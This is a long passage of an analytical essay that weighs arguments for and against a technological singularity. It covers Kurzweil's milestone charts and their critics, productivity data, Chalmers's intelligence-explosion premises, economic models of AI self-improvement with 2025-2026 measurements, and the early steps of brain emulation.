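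The data behind one version of the chart came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. The last seven are Greek democracy (2,437 years before 2000); the fall of Rome and the invention of zero (1,440); the Renaissance (539); the Industrial Revolution (223); modern physics, cars and aeroplanes (100); nuclear energy, the transistor and DNA (50); and the internet and the human genome (5). Across the whole list, each milestone is on average a little less than half as far from 2000 as the one before.

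That regularity produces the straight line. The line is flawed because distances that keep shrinking by a constant factor converge on the date they are measured from. If the pattern had continued, infinitely many milestones would have happened before 1 January 2000.

Kevin Drum, a journalist who broadly agreed with Kurzweil about machines, extended Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005). The printed chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When Drum continued the line to the previous month, it implied that inventions on the scale of the computer should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, and that the chart was meant only to show that the process had accelerated in the past. His reply is reasonable, but it means the chart is not evidence for any future date.

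Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, went further and argued that the chart would have pointed to "now" whenever somebody drew it. A Benjamin Franklin plotting history in 1800 would have found the singularity due in 1800. Whether Kelly is right depends on who chooses the events. If we use Modis's list and count back from 1800, the line breaks at its recent end, because the Industrial Revolution is only 23 years back but the next milestone comes 123 years after it. But someone in 1800 would have drawn up his own list and filled the eighteenth century with events that few people now remember. Kelly's point therefore holds, because people plainly remember recent events more readily than distant ones.

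Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that "singularity" refers to the event horizon around a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see. That does not explain the moving date, since people at any time find it hard to see far ahead.

The biologist P. Z. Myers argued that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil's defence is that he also plotted fifteen independent lists, from sources such as Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, and that together they fall along much the same line. This is good evidence that he did not choose the events to suit himself. But Modis, who collected the lists, says that only twelve were independent. One reached him without dates, which he filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One of the weaker lists was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

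Even fifteen independent lists would share a point of view, because people living around 2000 wrote them all. Modis admits that fading memory alone could produce the whole pattern. A friend told him he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

### The missing milestones

Modis nevertheless tried to use the milestones to choose between an exponential and an S-curve. He treated all of them as equally important and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the wait until the next one, so the shorter the wait, the more change a milestone must have brought. He then fitted both kinds of curve to the change per milestone. They fitted the past almost equally well but gave completely different forecasts.

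| Milestone after the internet | S-curve forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

(The exponential here runs from one milestone to the next. In calendar time it is hyperbolic, because the waits shrink by a constant factor, and it reaches infinite change around 2022.)

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reports that none of the five milestones due by 2021 had appeared. This is a fair refutation of the line on the chart, though Kurzweil had already said that nobody should extend it.

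Modis's milestone dates are a much weaker argument for the S-curve. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he decided that the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone on the scale of the internet. It came 28 years after the internet, while the S-curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential 14. The gap before that was 45 years. Modis concludes that change has peaked and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, but the slowdown is still only a forecast, and on his own dates the milestones have so far kept coming faster.

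His new dataset has the same weakness. ChatGPT supplied 25 of its 128 events, and Modis checked and edited those 25. He now thinks that memory bias is a small problem for the largest events of the last few centuries. He may be right, but people may later revise a physicist's judgement in 2025 that AI is as important as the printing press.

### How high is the ceiling?

To forecast with an S-curve, a forecaster needs to know where its ceiling is. Modis tries to infer the ceiling from Kurzweil's "knee". An exponential has no knee, but Modis reinterprets the word as the moment when a growing technology begins to affect society seriously. In his examples, this happened when growth had reached 7 to 13 percent of its ceiling. American oil production, for instance, was at about 7 percent in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. Modis concludes that if Kurzweil is right that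 computing is now at its knee, it can grow only about seven to fourteen times more.

This rule has predicted poorly since 2012. Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow at most another eightfold. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson chip, had 3.1 billion, which put the ceiling at around 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max laptop chip had 92 billion in 2023, which is much closer to continued exponential growth. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of people for some years. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 68 percent of the whole world was online in 2024.

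The sceptics who fit S-curves have relied on early data as heavily as the enthusiasts who fit exponentials. Kurzweil accepts that computing has a ceiling, but he and Modis disagree over whether computing will reach it before or after machines overtake people.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect a slowdown that does not depend on fitting curves. In October 2011, they argued in *MIT Technology Review* that human-level AI needs software as well as faster hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they saw of getting that software: understanding the brain scientifically in detail, duplicating brains, or engineering something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in brain science.

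Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprinted, they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because every closer look reveals more variation between neurons. They called this the complexity brake. A field with such a brake can gain researchers and better instruments every year and still not speed up. In an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they supposed that a singularity might occur some day, but that it would be "a very long time coming".

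In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not appear to have read his book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He argued that software had improved as well as hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms sped up the solution of one standard planning problem by a factor of about 43,000, while faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000. He also argued that the brain's complexity is limited because its design comes from the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of them relevant to the brain. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of a few patterns repeated many times.

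The point about software is good, though a precisely defined planning problem is much easier to improve on than intelligence in general. The genome argument proves less than it seems to. The genome's size limits how much of the brain's design can be *innate*, but a genome is more like a recipe than a wiring diagram. Growing a brain from it also takes living cells, a body and years of experience, and Kurzweil himself puts the connections in an adult brain at a hundred trillion. Knowing that the genome is short does little to explain how those connections work.

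Lincoln Cannon gave Allen a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. That is true in principle, but whoever builds the scanner still has to know which details to record.

AI developers have since taken the third way, building from scratch. They made the systems that converse, write programs and prove theorems in 2026 by training artificial neural networks on huge quantities of data, without needing a theory of the brain. The complexity brake has therefore turned out to be a weak objection to predictions of powerful machines. It still applies to repairing or copying a brain, which requires understanding the brain itself.

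### What the economic record shows

If technology in general were accelerating, economic growth should eventually accelerate too. Over the very long run, it has. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (2000), an economist at George Mason University, fitted the history of world output and found periods of steady exponential growth separated by abrupt changes. The hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years, the farming economy about every 909 years, and the industrial economy, once fully established, every 6.3 years. Each economy grew well over a hundred times faster than the one before it. If another change of the same size came, output would double every week or two.

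Hanson's sequence supports the idea that growth rates can jump enormously, so today's rates may not be permanent. But it contains only two jumps since people began to hunt, and the figures for early output are guesses based largely on population. His fitted curve approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world has not reached. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes 23 years to double. The pattern does not fit Kurzweil's law very well, because Hanson's growth rate is steady within each mode.

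Productivity growth in the leading economy, the United States, has slowed over the last century. Robert Gordon (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, calculates that output per hour rose by 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 1.6 percent a year from 1970 to 2014, the period in which computers spread. Gordon explains that electricity, running water, cars and antibiotics transformed almost every part of life and could do so only once. Computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work, and they raised productivity growth for about a decade from the mid-1990s.

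Defenders of acceleration reply that official statistics miss the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested this in 2017. He estimated that American output would have been about $3 trillion higher by 2015 if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004. He found that unmeasured benefits from digital technology were probably far too small to account for the difference.

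Productivity growth has recovered somewhat in more recent figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in output per hour at 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and 1.8 percent from then to early 2025, compared with an average of 2.1 percent since 1947. These figures are little evidence about the AI systems that companies have adopted since, but they show that productivity growth did not rise exponentially over a quarter of a century in which computing became exponentially cheaper.

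Nordhaus (2021) examined this mismatch in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* His answer depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, such as workers, buildings and materials. If they can do so easily, firms use more computing as it gets cheaper, its share of the economy rises towards 100 percent, and growth explodes. If they can't, whatever is still scarce limits what firms can produce, and computing's share of spending shrinks as its price falls, much as farming's share shrank when food became cheap.

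The first case should show signs well before any explosion, and Nordhaus looked for them in American data. Productivity growth should be rising, the share of income going to owners of capital should be growing at the expense of wages, and information technology should be making up a growing share of the capital stock. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that the threshold would still be about a century away if the trends continued.

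These tests are better than the milestone chart because Nordhaus said in advance what would count as evidence, and anyone can repeat them with new data. But like every method in this field, they rely on data from a time when computers could replace only a narrow range of human work. A machine that could do nearly all human work would change the quantity on which his answer depends.

### From computing to medicine and neuroscience

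Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* describes the argument for singularity as fundamentally a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow. The price of computing is at best an indirect measure of that growth, and an even less direct measure of progress in medicine and neuroscience.

Cheap computing speeds up the parts of a science that consist of calculation. Kurzweil's favourite case is the human genome project, which finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, though critics had said it would take thousands of years at the speed of the early machines. Reading DNA could speed up this way because the product is information and each machine can be smaller and faster than the last. But doctors could not tell from the sequence what most of the genes do, and the sequence alone cured very few diseases.

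Most of the work of testing a treatment is growing cells, recruiting patients and waiting to see whether they get better. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and one of those years is spent on computing. If computing became free and instant, the drug would still take nine years, and further improvements in chips would make no difference. A trial of a drug against ageing would have to wait longer than most for its results.

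Kurzweil stretches the trend a long way in his forecast for brain scanning. He predicted that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every important detail, and he relied on the law of accelerating returns to supply the speed and resolution. Cheaper transistors do not by themselves solve the problems of powering such a robot, getting its data out through the skull, or preventing it from causing a stroke.

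Computing could still transform these fields indirectly if it led to machines much better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments. Better choices would save many of the years researchers now spend on drugs that fail. But falling prices can't establish whether machines could do this.

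## Would machines that design better machines set off an intelligence explosion?

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines were better designers than people, a claim critics have disputed ever since. Such an explosion depends on machines that can do research, and cheaper computing alone does not produce them.

### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's reasoning as numbered premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He uses "AI++" for a machine as far above the most intelligent person in intelligence as that person is above a mouse.

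1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, ban or lack of interest stops capable designers from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows far more time than Kurzweil's timetable. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

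Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to build something that works the same way. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that such a machine would only seem to think. He avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence by what a system does, since a machine that merely behaved like a superintelligence would change the world just as much.

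The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot easily refine the process to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, since an upload is no more intelligent than its original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning, so this premise looks fairly safe.

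The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more capable than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as capable as the original designers. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 percent more capable than those designers. Chalmers's argument requires the thesis to hold only until machines become superintelligent.

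He offers little evidence for the thesis. He points out that Alan Turing differed only slightly from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both objections are good. The third premise needs evidence about how much progress research yields over many rounds, which a single case cannot provide.

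### Harder ideas

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines might come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then multiply many times over at an accelerating rate. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in the shallows, but the remaining ones are deeper and warier.

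His main evidence comes from economists. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, so it took eighteen times as much research to keep chips improving at the same percentage rate under Moore's law. Research productivity fell in other fields too. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

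Thorstad argues that machines would also find research increasingly difficult, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not the researcher. He is probably right, but rising difficulty is not enough to prevent an explosion, because machines also do more and better research as they improve. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the machines improve.

### The condition for acceleration

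Economists have a standard way to write this down. Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the amount of research effort going into them:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.7, a 1 percent increase in effort speeds up discovery by only about 0.7 percent, perhaps because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The parameter β is the rate at which improvement gets harder. If β is zero, the same effort always produces the same percentage growth, but if β is positive, that percentage falls as A rises.

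While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. Now suppose machines do all of it, and research effort rises in proportion to their capability. Then R can be replaced with A, and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the machines improve. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, the growth rate falls. Each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before, or about 87 percent as long when λ−β is 0.2 and about 115 percent as long when it is −0.2.

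These differences look small but compound quickly. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ−β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings in total (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |

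The top row shows hyperbolic growth, and its formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. In the bottom row, capability grows with the fifth power of time. That thousandfold improvement in twenty years would still transform the world, though people often say that progress would "fizzle out" in this case. Superhuman machines could therefore arrive without an intelligence explosion.

The most dramatic forecasts assume a much larger gap between λ and β. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. Once the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. In the formula, λ is 1 and β is 0, so research never gets harder. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. In his later work on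 the economics of an intelligence explosion, the central issue was how much growth comes from reinvesting intelligence in producing more intelligence.

The formula also changes what Bloom's figures imply. When a technology and the research effort behind it both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the first rate divided by the second. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to growth of about 35 percent a year. Research rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 7 percent a year. So λ was about five times β in the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. If the chips had been doing the research, so that doubling the transistors on one chip also doubled the research that went into the next, progress would have accelerated sharply.

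### From computing power to intelligence

Thorstad also objects that growth in computing power need not bring proportional growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement in performance.

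Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers acknowledges the general problem that rescaling a measure of intelligence can make his argument succeed or fail.

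The acceleration condition avoids this problem because it depends on how much more research a better machine gets done, regardless of how its intelligence is measured. But a version of Thorstad's point still applies. If a machine with twice the computing power does only slightly more useful research, the feedback is weak, even when λ is larger than β.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

One slow part can hold back a whole research process, as with drug trials. Thorstad points out that if machines make nine-tenths of the process instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

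Experiments may be the slow part of AI research. A researcher, human or machine, with an idea for a better training method has to test it on expensive chips. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million machine researchers with no extra chips would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

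Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, make the best-developed case on the other side. They argue that AI systems could keep improving algorithms on existing chips, so an explosion would not require new factories. They conclude from past data on AI algorithms that feedback might overcome diminishing returns. They recognise that training a new system takes months and that experiments are costly, but think researchers could find ways around both problems.

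An important unknown is therefore how well clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the relative prices of researchers and computing, but their findings were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the algorithms for the initial stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. This is less favourable to an explosion in software alone, because some better algorithms seem to help only when developers also have much more computing power.

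Data could be another bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that training data is easier to generate for programming and mathematics because the results can be checked. An AI system can write many maths problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and train its successor on them. A business plan or a proposed medical treatment is much harder to check. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that the various kinds of friction will add up, so that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

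Physical limits are the least disputed of Thorstad's objections, but they are little help in predicting when growth would stop. Transistors cannot shrink much further, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Growth must stop somewhere, but Chalmers argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

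Thorstad also uses world population to show how badly a growth curve can mislead. Population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth has slowed instead, as it would on an S-curve. This is a good warning against extrapolation, but the world still has about five times as many people as in 1900. AI progress could likewise stop accelerating and still take machines far beyond people.

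People, or the machines themselves, could also decide not to create the next generation, which Chalmers thought was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. If progress depends on ever more chips, local opposition to data centres could slow it. Such opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How strong is the feedback now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) try to put current numbers into the acceleration condition. They ask when AI would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if companies stop adding researchers and chips. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their mathematics because people use it for anything from a little help with coding to full automation.

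They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Their calculation has three steps.

The estimate begins with the return to research, λ/β. AI algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, so developers needed a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance. Research staff and computing for experiments had also been growing about threefold a year. The two rates are roughly equal, so λ/β is about 1.

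Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, so gaining one point requires making them about 15 percent more efficient. Since λ/β is 1, researchers need about 15 percent more effort after each one-point gain to keep improving the algorithms at the same rate.

If each extra point makes AI systems useful enough to add 15 percent to the total research effort, the systems make up for the added difficulty. If they add more, progress accelerates without outside help.

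The last step is to estimate how much each extra point adds to productivity, and the economists had almost no direct evidence for this. Anthropic's staff reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, which is below the 15 percent threshold. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make staff about nine times as productive.

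The real figure could easily be lower than 9 percent. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Technical workers METR later surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent a point. Research also speeds up less than the engineers' own work does, because much of research is waiting for experiments.

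The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Using tenfold instead of threefold raises λ/β to about 2 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, λ/β is lower and the threshold is higher.

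So the calculation shows what researchers need to measure, but it cannot yet settle the question. In a note about the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and described the calibration as very loose (METR, 2026).

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology forecaster and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam was more confident. He estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The economists' main figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong, but using the productivity gains from METR's survey raises that to between three and seven times, much closer to Naam's estimate. How far away an explosion looks therefore depends heavily on which self-reported productivity gains are used.

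### Measurements of AI progress

The outside measurements and the companies' own figures both show rapid change, but they measure different things.

| Measure | Who measured it | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task a model completes half the time | METR | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released February 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |
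| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | 2024 level | About 8 times as much by spring 2026 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | Anthropic | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

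METR measures AI models by their time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. It later corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20 percent, and other analysts have put the recent doubling time at around four months.

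The trend did speed up, but measured horizons are now close to 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The measure therefore cannot show whether progress accelerated again during 2026, when an effect from AI-led research would be most likely to appear.

The Epoch index has no such ceiling yet. It rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, but has since gained a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year. A rough check using the economists' figures suggests that the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training computing and the threefold improvement in algorithms would together add 16 to 18 points a year, enough to explain the gains without any extra contribution from AI researchers.

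The companies' figures are harder to interpret. Lines of code are a poor measure of research because a machine can write a lot of unnecessary code. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much work Claude leads, and people still supervise that work. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

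Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but that finding may already be out of date. Leighton Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that by November the company had acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025.

METR then examined Anthropic's progress using unpublished company data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes its main findings. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%".

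This is the best evidence so far that AI is noticeably speeding up its own development, because outsiders examined the data and ruled out one obvious alternative explanation. But the 80 percent is a guess, and outsiders cannot check the private data or compare Anthropic's internal index directly with the public one. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also summarises, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

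Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show that an explosion had begun. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why with a model much like the economists'. His threshold resembles Yudkowsky's chain reaction, except that each improvement must bring enough further improvement to outweigh the rising difficulty. A company can speed up by buying more chips while staying below that threshold. It can also cross the threshold unnoticed, because the early acceleration is slow. An AI industry that shares its discoveries can cross it even if no single company does.

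Burtsev's result makes the debate hard to settle with graphs of progress. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly warned that new data may not resolve the disagreement because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. Reactions to METR's findings varied accordingly. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than even, and complained that others were treating superintelligence that year as the default. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though someone who thought the chance was 5 percent might also have said yes.

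### Is intelligence a single ladder?

The argument so far assumes that a machine can have more or less intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the AI researcher François Chollet, and the business-school academics Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object that intelligence has no single scale. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but cannot recognise a face. If abilities vary independently, neither "more intelligent than a human" nor "an intelligence explosion" may have a clear meaning.

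Chollet supports the objection with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. He concludes that all intelligence is suited to particular kinds of problem and that general intelligence does not exist.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written by Yudkowsky, answers that nobody has to solve every possible problem. Most problems the theorem covers belong to universes without patterns, where past experience is useless. The real world has patterns, and some minds are better than others at finding them across a huge range of situations. Human brains, for example, evolved on Earth but worked well on the Moon. This reply to the theorem is convincing, though it does not show that all mental abilities rise together.

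Chalmers has a better answer, because his argument does not require general intelligence. It requires only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better programmers. Gains in that ability must also lead to gains in other abilities that people care about. If both conditions hold, an explosion can follow even if the word "intelligence" refers to nothing in particular.

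Results in mathematics have made the issue less abstract. In 2023, a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in a passage quoted by Noahpinion. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Patel says the system took 88 hours. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, but even a serious attempt would have been far beyond any system a few years earlier.

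This gives Kelly's side some support. The same company's agents still needed human help with many research tasks that take less than a day, so machine ability is extremely uneven. Despite this unevenness, machines competed with the best people at something very difficult. The objection is therefore right about intelligence in general, but it is a weak reason to expect machines to stay below human level in any particular field.

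The field that matters for an intelligence explosion is AI research, which Patel thinks resembles mathematics. Both have many unexplored ideas that a tireless system could work through one by one. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing whether a new training method works at large scale may take weeks on thousands of chips.

Running more machines in parallel may not help much with the hardest problems. OpenAI's result is widely credited to a large swarm of agents, but Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from the few available experiments that extra agents mostly add speed. They get through many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. He admits that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

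Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in certain fields than in all of them. The acceleration would probably appear first in software, games and mathematics, where machines can check answers quickly. It might later spread to other fields, for instance if machines discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples. Until then, programming and mathematics could advance quickly while experimental biology, on which both uploading and unlimited lifespan depend, was still limited by how fast experiments can be run.

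## Could a person's mind be moved from a brain to a computer?

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out the plan for uploading that researchers still follow. The plan is to preserve and scan a particular brain, turn the images into a software model that behaves essentially as the original does, and run the model with a body and surroundings.

Researchers call the result an emulation rather than a simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process behind it. The latest survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation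 would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

The plan depends on two large assumptions. The first is that a computer can compute whatever the brain does. The second is that the builders have a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

### Preserving and scanning

The scan destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, embed it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, thousands of times thinner than a hair. An electron microscope photographs each slice. Software then traces every branch of every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as joining two neurons into one. The finished map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome.

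P. Z. Myers, who has studied zebrafish, objected in 2012 that fixing chemicals take time to soak into even a tiny fish brain, and that the cells change while they die. A human brain has roughly 15 million times the volume of a larval zebrafish's. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by pumping the chemicals through the blood vessels, which run close to every neuron. In 2018 such a method won a prize for preserving a whole pig brain well enough to trace its connections.

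Preservation also loses the brain's electrical activity. That may not matter for lasting memories, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and those patients wake up remembering their lives. The memories must therefore be stored in something that persists without it, though that could be molecular detail that an electron microscope does not show.

Expert opinion is divided. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked more than 300 American doctors how likely it was that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for a future revival. The median answer was 25.5 percent, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. Most doctors know little about how brains store memories, so their estimate is only a rough guide. Zeleznikow-Johnston also surveyed neuroscientists, who gave a median estimate of about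 40 percent for the chance that somebody could extract any long-term memories from a well-preserved brain.

The first complete connectome came from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published it in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens.

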